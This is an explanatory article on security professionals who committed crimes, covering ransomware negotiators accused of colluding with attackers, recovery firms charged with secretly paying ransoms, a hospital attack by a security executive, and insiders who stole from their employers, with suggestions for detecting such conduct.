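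Krebs also reports, citing two sources, that FBI investigators believe at least one executive at a US firm helped run Shinywire, a website that ShinyHunters used to press victims to pay. The site operated from about May to October 2026 and listed nearly 100 organisations. The article's headline refers to this allegation, which does not concern Dubrovsky. Krebs did not name the executive or the firm because prosecutors had not charged anyone there.

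Reuters could not reach Dubrovsky or his attorneys in the days after the arrest, so the early coverage doesn't include his response to the charges. Prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody until trial. On 25 November, *Florida ransomware recovery CEO indicted for allegedly paying hacker ransoms* (Greig, 2026) reported that a cybersecurity executive had been "arrested and indicted" over alleged involvement in the group that hacked the FBI. Greig doesn't name the executive, but the description fits Dubrovsky.

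### How to tell negotiation from collusion

An honest negotiator also has to talk to criminals. The attackers may hold the only working key to a client's files, and only they can say what they would accept for it. Before paying, a client will want them to prove that the key works and that they have the data they claim.

Victims can have good reasons to talk to their attackers even if they never pay. Dubrovsky made this case in a book on cyber extortion that he published shortly before his arrest. According to its Amazon listing, which Krebs quotes, talking can help a victim test the attackers' claims, gather information and gain time. This is conventional advice and isn't evidence against him. Because such contact can be legitimate, a prosecutor or an employer can't treat messages to a ransomware group as proof of a crime, however many or friendly they are.

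Clients can start by insisting on being able to read the negotiation. In 2024, a small accounting firm that had lost access to all its data in a LockBit attack turned to RansomwareHelp, a recovery company that said it never negotiated with attackers. Krebs (2026) recounts in *CTO of 'RansomwareHelp' Indicted for Wire Fraud* that Paul Ihme, co-founder of the security firm Soteria, later reviewed the network and found only one copy of the ransom note, in a backup, although attackers usually leave one on every machine. The note contained the details needed to open LockBit's chat, which showed that someone had been negotiating for several days without the client's knowledge.

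Ihme believes that RansomwareHelp deleted the other notes to keep the client out of the chat. The accounting firm switched to a more established company, which negotiated a payment to LockBit. The firm paid about half of the $438,880 that RansomwareHelp had quoted. Prosecutors have since charged RansomwareHelp's co-founder with fraud over secret ransom payments, but he has not been convicted.

A client who can read the chat should still be careful about joining in. RansomwareHelp kept bargaining after the new negotiator arrived, so LockBit was hearing from two people who claimed to act for the same victim. LockBit was already annoyed by the delay and threatened to raise the ransom by $100,000 for each further day. Read-only access would let a client check on its negotiator without this risk.

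Such access would not have exposed Martino, because his clients could already read the visible chat and the evidence was in a channel they didn't know about. DigitalMint's new system for logging its negotiators' work would likewise miss messages sent from a personal phone or laptop. Logging would still be useful if the firm also required negotiators to register every account they use with criminals and banned all other contact. Using an unregistered account would then break the rules whatever was said there, so an employer could act without proving collusion.

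Clients can also limit what a negotiator is able to leak. Martino told BlackCat that he would pass on the maximum once he learned it, so someone still had to tell him. The client and its insurer could keep the limit to themselves and approve one offer at a time. This would slow the negotiation, and a negotiator could still leak hints, such as that the insurer was being cautious or that a higher offer was coming. But in the example above, hints were worth $1.25 million on average, compared with $5 million for the exact maximum. A written record of who learned the limit, and when, would also help an investigator if the attackers suddenly seemed to know it.

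It would also be useful to record how each ransom compared with the most the client was willing to pay. In the bargaining example, clients who pay an extortionist who doesn't know their limit pay $5 million less than that limit on average, while clients whose negotiator has betrayed them pay the full amount. In real cases, some honest negotiations will also end at the limit because the attackers guessed well or the client was desperate. With only a handful of cases per negotiator, a firm couldn't treat repeated payments at the limit as proof, but it could use them to decide whose cases to review, especially if the attackers kept refusing lower offers and then settled as soon as the limit was reached.

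Negotiators who hear early from criminals about a new victim could write down when and how they heard, and promptly warn the victim or the police. A dated warning would be good evidence that they were gathering intelligence to help the victim. If Krebs's source is right about Dubrovsky and the FBI data, investigators became suspicious partly because there was no warning.

Payments also leave traces. BlackCat paid Martino a portion of the ransoms, and anyone can follow Bitcoin transfers on the public ledger. An employer would struggle to link such payments to its staff, because it doesn't know which wallets they own and a mixing service can hide the route. Investigators can seize devices and compel exchanges to identify customers, so a firm may help most by preserving the exact address, time and amount of every ransom it handles.

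In both cases, investigators seem to have found the first strong evidence on the criminals' side, while looking for someone else. A wider law enforcement action reportedly exposed Martino, and Krebs's source traces the suspicions about Dubrovsky to an arrested hacker's messages.

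## Owners of security firms who committed fraud or attacks

Sygnia and DigitalMint could dismiss their employees once federal authorities told them about the crimes, but that remedy isn't available when the suspect owns or runs the firm. The owner hires the staff, decides what clients hear and vouches for everyone's honesty. DigitalMint's rule that a founder must oversee every negotiation would not protect anyone from a dishonest founder.

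In the autumn of 2026, US prosecutors brought fraud charges against Zohar Pinhasi, the owner of the Florida recovery firm MonsterCloud, and Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, a co-founder of another Florida firm, RansomwareHelp. They allege that each man claimed to unlock victims' files by technical means, secretly paid the attackers for the key, and billed the victims much more than the ransom. Prosecutors don't accuse either man of breaking into a computer, and no court has convicted them.

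Vikas Singla was chief operating officer of Securolytics, a network security company in Atlanta, and has admitted attacking a hospital's systems.

### Why a recovery firm might hide a ransom payment

Nobody can break well-made ransomware without the key. Fabian Wosar, head of research at the antivirus company Emsisoft, explains the exceptions in *The Trade Secret*, Dudley and Kao's 2019 ProPublica investigation of the recovery business. Researchers can unlock files if the criminals made a programming mistake, or if a security lapse gives researchers access to the criminals' server. Wosar and other experts publish such fixes for free. A company's claim that it alone can unlock a strain is therefore unlikely to be true, but few victims know enough to doubt it.

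Many victims would like the claim to be true. The police chief of Trumann, Arkansas, whose department hired MonsterCloud after an attack, told Dudley and Kao that spending taxpayers' money on a ransom was "the nuclear option", and he believed MonsterCloud had spared him from it. Other victims may have preferred not to know whether a ransom was paid. A former negotiator at a different recovery firm said that some clients asked for a receipt that didn't list the bitcoin payment separately, which gave them "plausible deniability". Such clients would be weak witnesses in a fraud trial.

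No US law forbids ransom payments in general, though the Treasury can ban payments to particular recipients, so these cases depend on what the firm told the client. Dudley and Kao describe a real estate broker in Alaska whose attackers wanted 4 bitcoin, then worth about $1,680. A recovery firm charged $6,000 and unlocked a set of files in 45 minutes, which made the broker's IT consultant suspicious. The FBI obtained records showing that the firm had sent 4 bitcoin to the attackers. According to the broker, an agent said the firm had acted legally if it was open about paying, but perhaps not if it claimed to have the technology to unlock the files itself. The firm's chief executive acknowledged the payment and said he regretted that the client felt misled. Prosecutors had not publicly charged anyone at the firm when the article appeared.

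The 2026 cases depend on the same distinction. Both men are charged with wire fraud, which is using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception.

### MonsterCloud

Pinhasi describes himself as a former IT security intelligence officer in the Israeli military. MonsterCloud's website offered "guaranteed results" and urged victims not to pay. When Dudley and Kao asked whether the company itself paid ransoms, Pinhasi declined to answer. He said its methods were a trade secret and that it never promised to recover data in any particular way.

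Wosar had already tested that in December 2016. He and another researcher wrote ransomware and infected one of their own computers with it. They then contacted MonsterCloud and several other recovery firms, posing as a victim who didn't want to pay. They sent each firm some encrypted files and a fake ransom note with an email address for the attacker and an identifying code. The firms said they could decrypt the files. Soon anonymous offers to pay arrived at the attacker's address, and Wosar traced them to the firms, including MonsterCloud. Pinhasi later said he couldn't recall the case and was certain his company had not promised to decrypt the files.

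MonsterCloud could defend itself by pointing to its contract with the Trumann police, which said that if every means of direct decryption failed, the firm would try "communicating with the cyber attacker". A careful reader might have taken this as a warning, but the contract did not mention payment. It described the recovery method as proprietary and said the firm wouldn't explain it. The police chief said MonsterCloud assured the department that it had paid nothing. But Wosar and another ransomware specialist, Michael Gillespie, told Dudley and Kao that nobody knew how to decrypt the strain involved, so the company must have paid.

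*Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims* (Dudley, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Pinhasi in September 2026. He appeared in federal court in New York on 7 October to face two counts of wire fraud and one of wire fraud conspiracy, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026) that he billed clients over $19 million and sent attackers over $8 million. In one case, around August 2023, he allegedly paid a ransom of about $8,200 and charged the client about $150,000.

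Prosecutors also have a message that could help them prove Pinhasi knew the advertising was false. In May 2019, one of the company's paid spokespersons asked him whether it really had its own decryption software, and he allegedly replied that it had no proprietary technology for decrypting ransomware (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware recovery firm boss charged with secretly paying attackers and overcharging victims*). ProPublica published its investigation that same month, which may be why the spokesperson asked.

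If the August 2023 allegation is right, MonsterCloud was still doing this four years after a national news organisation described the practice in detail. Victims could have found the article by searching for the company's name, but people who need their files back within days may not look very hard. *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers* (Greig, 2026) reports that MonsterCloud did not respond to requests for comment on the charges.

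### RansomwareHelp and the FBI sting

RansomwareHelp opened in 2020. According to Krebs, the company claimed on its website that it had a success rate above 99%, a team of 80 experts and 28 years of experience, and that it never paid or negotiated with attackers. Krebs identified it as the "Company A" in court documents. He describes Palacio as its chief technology officer, while Greig calls him its chief executive.

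In June 2026 the FBI set up a sting much like Wosar's, with agents playing both the victim and the attacker. Thalen (2026), in *To Catch a Ransomware Scammer, FBI Posed as Both Victim and Attacker*, sets out the steps that prosecutors allege:

- An FBI employee encrypted several files on a computer belonging to a fictitious Rhode Island business and left a ransom note. On 8 June, an agent playing the victim met the company and said the business did not want to pay. The company charged $2,750 for an initial assessment.
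- On 14 June, Palacio emailed the supposed attacker to ask for the lowest possible price. He accepted an offer of 0.2 bitcoin, worth roughly $13,000.
- On 16 June, his business associate told the victim that the files could be decrypted for $13,260. The FBI paid.
- On 17 June, Palacio went back to the attacker and asked to pay only $4,000. The attacker proposed $6,000.
- On 19 June, Palacio paid 0.0948 bitcoin, worth $6,003. He received the key five days later.

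Unlike a real client, the FBI could read both sides of the deal, so it could compare what the company told the victim with what Palacio was telling the attacker at the time. It had also sold Palacio the key, so it knew he had bought it.

Greig reports that officers arrested Palacio in Las Vegas on 22 October. In November, a grand jury in Rhode Island indicted him on three counts of wire fraud, which carry maximum sentences totaling 60 years. The court released him on bond on 20 November. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (2026), he used the proceeds to help buy several properties in Florida.

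The indictment also covers real clients. The largest amount Thalen mentions is the $720,000 charged to a business in Kansas. Palacio allegedly paid the attackers about $445,000 of that and kept the rest.

The accounting firm that found RansomwareHelp secretly negotiating with LockBit in 2024 had received an elaborate written proposal from the company. Krebs quotes its description of "510 preconfigured forensic servers" around the world, which would supposedly attack the encryption by brute force. The proposal also listed types of encryption the company said it could break, including SHA-256, which is a hashing algorithm rather than encryption. It turns data into a short fingerprint and has no key to recover. A specialist would have spotted the error immediately, but Paul Ihme, who reviewed the accounting firm's network, said RansomwareHelp mainly sought out small and medium-sized businesses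 without much technical knowledge.

RansomwareHelp had also insisted on unrestricted remote access to the accounting firm's network. Ihme acknowledged that this could have been innocent, since it spared the client from finding and sending files. But an honest firm could have asked for a copy of the ransom note instead. In the chat, RansomwareHelp begged LockBit not to tell the victim about the negotiation. This put RansomwareHelp in a weak position, because LockBit could have threatened to expose it if it didn't pay enough.

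### What the clients lost

The alleged markups vary a great deal.

| Case | Charged to client | Ransom paid | Difference | Charge ÷ ransom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonsterCloud, all clients | More than $19 million | More than $8 million | About $11 million | 2.4 |
| MonsterCloud, August 2023 | About $150,000 | About $8,200 | About $141,800 | 18 |
| RansomwareHelp, Kansas business | $720,000 | About $445,000 | About $275,000 | 1.6 |
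| RansomwareHelp, FBI sting | $16,010 | $6,003 | $10,007 | 2.7 |

The $150,000 bill in the MonsterCloud case was not typical. Across all clients, the company allegedly charged a little over twice what it paid. Part of the $11 million difference covered staff and other costs.

How much a client lost depends on what it would otherwise have done. In the sting, hiring RansomwareHelp cost the victim about $3,000 more than paying the first agreed price directly, which was about $13,000. An honest negotiator who won the same discount would have passed it on, so the victim would have spent about $6,000 plus the negotiator's fee. About $7,000 of RansomwareHelp's $10,007 came from the discount that Palacio allegedly obtained after the client had paid.

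A firm that charges a fixed price and pays the ransom out of it earns more when the ransom falls, so it has an incentive to bargain hard. Martino, who sold information that helped keep ransoms high, had the opposite incentive. When a firm pays the ransom secretly, its clients lose out because they don't know there is a saving to claim.

Clients also lose the chance to decide whether to pay criminals. Lamar County, Texas, hired MonsterCloud after an attack on its sheriff's office in 2018. Dudley and Kao report that the county's network administrator told the company that the county would not pay the ransom, and got no answer. The administrator still believed in 2019 that nobody had paid. A client that doesn't know about a payment also can't check whether the recipient is under sanctions. The recovery firm in the Alaska case had also paid the operators of the SamSam ransomware. The US government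 later identified them as Iranians, and the Treasury then banned payments to digital currency addresses linked to them.

Regular payments can also lead to a relationship with the attackers. The firm's former negotiator told Dudley and Kao that the SamSam attackers began recommending the firm to their victims. The chief executive denied any close relationship. A lawyer the reporters consulted said such prior understandings could amount to a criminal conspiracy. Another group, GandCrab, had a box on its payment page where recovery firms could enter a discount code earned by paying an earlier ransom. A firm can take such a discount without agreeing to help the attackers, but it then profits from being their repeat customer. The announced charges against Pinhasi and Palacio don't include helping attackers extort anyone.

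### The attack on Gwinnett Medical Center

Singla's company sold network security to health care organisations. On 27 September 2018, he attacked Gwinnett Medical Center, which had hospitals in Duluth and Lawrenceville, Georgia. The HIPAA Journal's *IT Security Company COO Pleads Guilty to Conducting Cyberattack to Win Business* describes what he admitted.

Singla sent a command that changed a configuration template on the Duluth hospital's internal phone system, disabling more than 200 handsets. Doctors and nurses used them to communicate, including in "code blue" emergencies, when a patient needs immediate resuscitation. He also took the names, birth dates and sex of about 300 patients from a password-protected digitising device, then made more than 200 printers print the data with the words "WE OWN YOU".

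Over the next few days he publicised the attack by having a Twitter account post 43 messages saying that the medical center had been hacked, each with one patient's details. He then emailed potential clients, citing the attack and offering Securolytics' services. The attack cost the medical center $817,804.12. Reports of the case do not mention Securolytics winning any contracts as a result.

A grand jury indicted Singla in June 2021 on 17 counts of damaging protected computers and one count of obtaining information from a protected computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Operating Officer of Network Security Company Charged with Cyberattack* said he acted partly for financial gain. Singla first pleaded not guilty. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the charges, but another federal judge rejected the recommendation in March 2023. That November, Singla pleaded guilty to one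 count of intentional damage.

That count carried up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors agreed to recommend 57 months of probation, including home detention. His lawyers had said prison would interfere with his treatment for a rare terminal cancer and a dangerous vascular condition. The judge sentenced him in June 2024 to two years of home detention, after he paid more than $800,000 in restitution, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IT security exec sentenced for cyberattack on Georgia hospital*. In a court filing, his lawyers called his conduct "extremely reckless and potentially dangerous".

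The accounts of the case don't describe Gwinnett as a client of Securolytics or say that Singla used access from his job. His work may have taught him how hospital networks operate, but his motive is more clearly linked to his business. Frightened hospitals are more likely to buy security, which he sold. An ordinary criminal would have had to extort the medical center or sell the patients' data to make money, whereas Singla could hope to profit from other hospitals without contacting his victim. His sales emails were also hard to recognise as part of a crime, because security companies often mention recent attacks when they look for customers.

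The indictment alleged that Singla had help from people it did not name. His plea doesn't establish that anyone else at Securolytics knew about the attack. He was an executive, and the Justice Department did not describe him as the company's owner.

### What the firms' credentials failed to show

MonsterCloud was a registered company with customers and people who recommended it, all things that a client, insurer or AI developer is likely to check first when assessing a security company.

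Registration records show that a company legally exists and can expose some false claims. Pinhasi told Dudley and Kao that he had led MonsterCloud since 2003, but Florida's records showed that it began in 2013. In 2003 he had co-founded a different computer company. This discrepancy might have prompted more questions, but corporate registers don't show how a firm recovers data.

The customers were real, and many got their files back, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the firms were honest, because a key bought from the attackers also restores files. Four local law enforcement agencies praised MonsterCloud on its website. Dudley and Kao spoke to officials at three of them, and all believed that the company had recovered their data without paying the ransom. The chief deputy at a Mississippi sheriff's office recommended the company to other victims once or twice a month. These officials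 seem to have been sincere, but they were repeating what the company had told them. Trumann and Lamar County had also received the service free in return for their testimonials; Trumann would otherwise have paid $75,000.

The company's most impressive supporter was a former deputy director of the FBI, who praised its "proprietary technology" in a promotional video. He told the reporters that MonsterCloud paid him through a speakers' bureau and that Pinhasi had written the script. He also said that, as he understood it, the company's business model was to pay the ransom. Viewers would reasonably have trusted the claim about technology because of his career, but he had not tested it.

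Other endorsements may not have come from clients. MonsterCloud's website showed 58 five-star reviews, some under the names of celebrities. Several of the reviewers had also praised a nearby skin-care business that shared MonsterCloud's marketing director. Pinhasi said the reviews were genuine, but the company soon removed them.

Clients would have had difficulty checking individual staff because some used false names. Lamar County's administrator was impressed by a MonsterCloud expert called Zack Green. Green's email signature listed several titles that were not real industry credentials, specialists told Dudley and Kao. Pinhasi admitted in 2019 that the name was an alias but would not say whose. The 2026 charges list it as one of Pinhasi's own aliases, which would mean the owner himself was handling the county's case.

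In January 2019 Tim Anderson, an IT consultant in Houston, approached MonsterCloud about a client whose attackers wanted about $7,000. The company asked for $2,500 for an analysis and up to $25,000 for the recovery. When it wouldn't give Anderson a technical explanation of how it would unlock the files, he suspected that it would pay the ransom and keep the difference. His client instead hired a firm that paid the ransom openly.

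Clients who lack Anderson's knowledge could ask the firm which flaw in the ransomware it plans to exploit, and then ask an independent researcher whether that flaw exists. They could also require a written statement of any payment to the attackers, with the amount and the transaction record. A dishonest owner could lie in the statement, but would find it harder to claim later that the client had misunderstood. An insurer that sends many clients to the same recovery firm could run a test like Wosar's. He needed only one colleague, a spare computer and some home-made ransomware to catch MonsterCloud almost ten years before the indictment.

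None of these checks would have exposed Singla, because his plan did not require Securolytics to deceive its own clients. A customer who tested its products or asked how they worked would have learned nothing about an attack on another organization's hospital.

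## Staff who stole from or extorted their own employers

Singla is not known to have used access from his job when he attacked a hospital. Other insiders stole from or extorted the employers that had given them passwords. When such a person copies a file, the system usually records a permitted action by a valid user. The copying is often a crime because of something the system doesn't record, such as who will receive the copy.

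Peter Williams, who ran a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Nickolas Sharp, who was responsible for cloud security at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, pleaded guilty to damaging a computer, fraud and lying to the FBI. Ashley Liles, a security analyst at the British company Oxford Biomedica, admitted blackmail and unauthorised access to a board member's email. The security company CrowdStrike dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of his screen, but did not name him or mention any charges.

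### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. In 2016 he joined one of the firms that the defence contractor L3Harris later bought and merged into a subsidiary called Trenchant. Trenchant finds flaws in phones and software and builds exploits for them. Williams became its general manager in October 2024, more than two years after he began stealing from it.

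Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, so outsiders couldn't reach it remotely. But Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's data, activity and logs, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He copied exploits onto a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero.

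Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes Williams's sales, using the facts filed with his guilty plea. In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell his first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He sold seven more, including one for $2 million in December 2023 and one for $500,000 in June 2025. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, of which he received about $1.3 million. Some of the rest depended on the exploits still working after software updates, and the broker also paid for support, in one case at $10,000 a month. These terms probably gave him a reason to stay at Trenchant, where he could get the updated code.

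Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and money troubles. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, and blamed his taste for luxury. His lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products and that nobody had shown Williams knew they would reach the Russian government. But Operation Zero had announced in September 2023 that it was buying exploits for a "non-NATO country". The $2 million price Williams agreed to that December was in line with the prices in the announcement, so he had probably read it.

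The US Treasury has since sanctioned Operation Zero, which it said sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US*. The Treasury did not name the user in the passage The Stack quotes.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 the court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors wanted $35 million in restitution, based on Williams's own estimate of what just two of the tools were worth. Zero Day reports that the court eventually ordered $11.3 million, almost nine times what he had received. The companies submitted their evidence of losses under seal, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the real damage.

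### Nickolas Sharp and the breach at Ubiquiti

Sharp administered the Amazon Web Services account that Ubiquiti used to run part of its operations. He also had the highest level of access to the company's GitHub account, where it stored source code. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used these accounts to copy gigabytes of confidential data.

He hid behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes a user's internet traffic through another computer so that websites don't see the user's own address. SecureWorld (2021) quotes the indictment's account of the main theft, which began on 21 December:

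- At 9:58 p.m., Sharp logged in to GitHub. A minute later he connected again through the VPN, using a high-level company account, and began copying.
- At 2:16 a.m., the copying stopped. The internet connection at his home had failed at about the same time.
- At 2:54 a.m., the connection came back. About a minute later the copying resumed, this time from his home address, without the VPN.
- Between 3:04 and 5:31 a.m., he copied about 155 collections of code, with the VPN hiding his address again.

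The outage exposed Sharp, and investigators also found that he had bought a 27-month VPN subscription through his own PayPal account in July 2020. He told FBI agents that he had not used the service before the breach came to light. When they showed him the purchase records, he said someone else must have used his PayPal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*.

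Sharp had tried to destroy evidence by setting certain AWS logs to be deleted after one day, and he changed his session names to make coworkers appear responsible. Ubiquiti had let one person run its cloud systems, secure them and decide how long to keep their records. But his home IP address appeared in GitHub activity, which the AWS setting didn't cover, and he had no control over the records of his internet provider or PayPal.

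When Ubiquiti discovered the breach, it assigned Sharp to the response team. In January 2021, while on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million, in exchange for returning the data and revealing a "backdoor" into the company's systems. Ubiquiti refused. Three minutes before the deadline, Sharp sent an employee a link to some of the stolen files, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*.

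The FBI searched his home on 24 March 2021. Within days he was posing as a whistleblower, telling the press that an unknown hacker had taken control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts and that the company had mishandled the breach. He also tried to get regulators to investigate. Ubiquiti's shares fell about 20% over 30 and 31 March, losing more than $4 billion in market value. Prosecutors link the fall to the resulting articles, and the timing supports that, although investors were also learning more about a real breach.

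The journalist Brian Krebs had relied on Sharp as his only source. In August 2022, Krebs on Security (2022) apologised to Ubiquiti and withdrew the articles. Sharp would have been hard to recognise as a fraud because he was a real employee who knew the details of a real breach. But Ubiquiti gave a clue in its reply to the original coverage, saying the perpetrator had "intricate knowledge of our cloud infrastructure", according to TechTarget's *Former Ubiquiti engineer arrested for inside threat attack*.

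Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to three of the four counts against him. He then claimed the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made Ubiquiti safer. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that the judge rejected this claim. A drill doesn't require a ransom demand or an attempt to incriminate colleagues. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*.

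### Ashley Liles and another criminal's ransom demand

Liles tried to profit from an attack that someone else had started. In February 2018 an intruder broke into the systems of Oxford Biomedica, a gene and cell therapy company, and demanded £300,000 in bitcoin, according to The Comet. Liles investigated the attack with his colleagues and the police.

He also got into a board member's email and replaced the payment details in the intruder's message with his own, according to Bitdefender's *IT employee goes to prison for attempting to redirect ransomware payment*. He then wrote to the company, pretending to be the intruder. If the company had paid him, the real intruder would still have been unpaid and might have demanded the money again.

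Liles abused his role in the investigation as much as any technical access. He knew that a ransom demand had arrived and who would decide whether to pay. He pleaded guilty to unauthorised access, so he had no right to open the board member's email, but his job may have given him the technical means. The company was vulnerable because it received the payment instructions by email, where someone with access to the mailbox could change them. Someone outside the IT department could have kept the original message and checked the bitcoin address against it before the company paid.

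The South East Regional Organised Crime Unit, which handled the case, said Liles had opened the board member's emails more than 300 times. Records of that access led the police to his home. He had wiped his devices a few days before his arrest, but officers recovered the data. IT Brew's *UK security analyst goes rogue, blows it* (2023) reports that he pleaded guilty in May 2023, more than five years after the attack. In July the court sentenced him to three years and seven months in prison.

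### The CrowdStrike screenshots

In November 2025, hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted images of CrowdStrike's internal systems on Telegram. The group had links to ShinyHunters, the extortion group in the Dubrovsky case. One image showed a page that employees use to open company applications.

CrowdStrike said it had dismissed a "suspicious insider" the previous month after an internal investigation found that he had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. The company said that nobody had compromised its systems, that its customers had remained protected, and that it had passed the case to law enforcement.

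The hackers also said they had got into CrowdStrike through Gainsight, a company whose software helps businesses manage customer relationships, but CrowdStrike denied this. ShinyHunters told the news site BleepingComputer that it had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to the network. The group said he had supplied authentication cookies, small files that can let someone use an account without logging in again, but that CrowdStrike had already cut off his access.

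The images support CrowdStrike's admission that an employee shared what he could see, but they don't show that the hackers could log in. The group had reason to exaggerate, since breaking into a famous security company would frighten its other victims, and CrowdStrike had reason to play down the damage. Both accounts agree that the company stopped the employee before the hackers could use his access.

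The employee misused his permission to view internal pages. Controls on file transfers would not stop him from photographing a screen with a phone. CrowdStrike has not explained how it identified him, but if its dates are right, it caught him before the hackers posted the images, whereas Trenchant learned of its losses from the FBI.

### How a suspect can steer an investigation

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company began an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it.

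The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used one of its devices to access the internet. Williams may not have needed to falsify anything to get this result. He was a manager who stole using his own access, so an investigator looking for signs of a break-in could honestly report finding none.

In February 2025, Trenchant called one of its developers to its London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. Williams told him by video that the company suspected him of working for another firm and was suspending him. It later fired him. Colleagues told the developer that the company believed he had stolen exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He said he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome, which the company could have checked in its access records. (He was probably not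 the former employee in the inquiry's findings, since Trenchant had given those to the FBI the previous November, while he still worked there.)

Prosecutors say that Williams stood by while a developer who worked under him took the blame for what Williams had done. It is less clear whether he deliberately directed suspicion at the developer. Because he was overseeing the inquiry, he could have protected himself just by not correcting the mistake.

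Overseeing the inquiry would also have let Williams learn what the company knew. In June 2025 he sold another exploit and delivered it a few days before his first interview with the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice says his dealings with the broker continued after that interview. The known dates suggest he was by then collecting payment for the June sale rather than stealing more code. He may have been confident that investigators were looking elsewhere, or simply reckless.

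Sharp had less authority but could still mislead his colleagues. The false session names led them to suspect innocent people, and the ransom note's offer to reveal a backdoor encouraged them to look for a way an outsider might have got in. If they asked why his account had opened a key that the attacker used two minutes later, he could suggest that the attacker had stolen his password. This would have been plausible, since attackers often use stolen passwords and the team had no obvious reason to doubt him.

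Companies have sensible reasons to put such people on investigations. After a breach they need someone who understands the affected systems, and the people who understand them best usually have the most access. Early on, a company may also assume that the attacker is an outsider, and at Oxford Biomedica there was an outside attacker.

### Keeping the logs and the investigation separate

A company can make it harder for an insider to destroy evidence by immediately copying each log entry to storage controlled by different people, where the original system's administrators cannot delete the copies or shorten how long they are kept. At Ubiquiti, Sharp's one-day limit would then have erased only the originals. The company could also have set an alert for any change to how long it kept its logs, though someone would still have had to ask Sharp to explain the change.

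BTW Media points out that when an insider can delete logs, customers have less reason to trust a company's statement that there is "no evidence" of harm. Ubiquiti said after the press coverage that the attacker had not compromised or even targeted customer data. That may well be true, but Sharp had tampered with some of the records that could have confirmed it.

Separate logs help only if someone reviews them without assuming that a valid login is innocent. Trenchant could have recorded every portable drive connected to its secure network and sent the list to L3Harris for review. Williams might have had a plausible reason for each copy, but he would have had to give it to someone who didn't report to him. Such a list wouldn't reveal photographs of a screen, but a company could display the user's name faintly across sensitive pages so that a leaked image shows whose account was open.

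The same separation can protect an investigation. Nobody who had access to the stolen material, however senior, should control the evidence or choose the suspects. At Trenchant, where the general manager had access, the investigator could have reported to L3Harris's lawyers or board. Bringing in outsiders is not enough if they depend on the suspect for information. At Oxford Biomedica, Liles was working alongside the police. An outside responder can also be dishonest, as Goldberg was.

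Many companies would lose the people who know how to restore their systems if they excluded everyone with access from the response. A company can instead let those people make repairs and answer questions while someone else collects the logs, decides where to look and keeps the findings confidential. This will slow the response, and a very small firm may have to pay an outsider to investigate. The company should also preserve the evidence before repairs begin, because rebuilding a machine can erase the traces of an intruder or a colleague.

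In July 2025 Williams explained to FBI agents how an insider could copy code from the secure network to a portable device without triggering the company's detection systems. He later admitted that he had done this himself. On 6 August agents interviewed him again at Trenchant's Washington office, while others prepared to search his home. For about an hour they asked what he knew about Operation Zero, and he pretended to know nothing useful. Then they showed him receipts for the broker's payments, copies of his contracts and evidence that he had used anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him the same day.

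## Testers and researchers who attacked outsiders

Williams, Sharp and Liles attacked their own employers, whose systems recorded at least some of what they did. A security professional who attacks strangers from a private computer may leave no trace at work.

The Dutch hacker Pepijn van der Stap stole data and extorted its owners while working for a security company and volunteering for a group that warns organisations about flaws in their systems. A court in Amsterdam convicted him in 2023, and he returned to security work after his release from prison. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested him in their investigation of ShinyHunters, the extortion group that broke into the FBI's recruitment website. He has not been tried in that case.

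### A security job and a volunteer post

Krebs (2026) reports in *Dutch Police Arrest 'Reformed' Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* that before his first arrest, van der Stap was a software engineer at Hadrian, a cybersecurity start-up in Amsterdam. He also volunteered at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit whose members look for weaknesses in systems on the internet and warn the owners. During the same period, he used the name Umbreon to extort companies and offer stolen data on criminal forums.

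The attacks probably began before the volunteering. Techzine's *Dutch hacker gets four-year prison term for extorting companies, money laundering* dates them from August 2020 to January 2023, whereas DIVD said in February 2023 that Van der Stap had been an active volunteer "in the past year". He said that he had done most of his criminal hacking before he took on legitimate roles, according to CyberMaterial's *Dutch Cybercriminal Sentenced* (2023). The dates are compatible with his claim, but they also show that the attacks continued after he began legitimate work.

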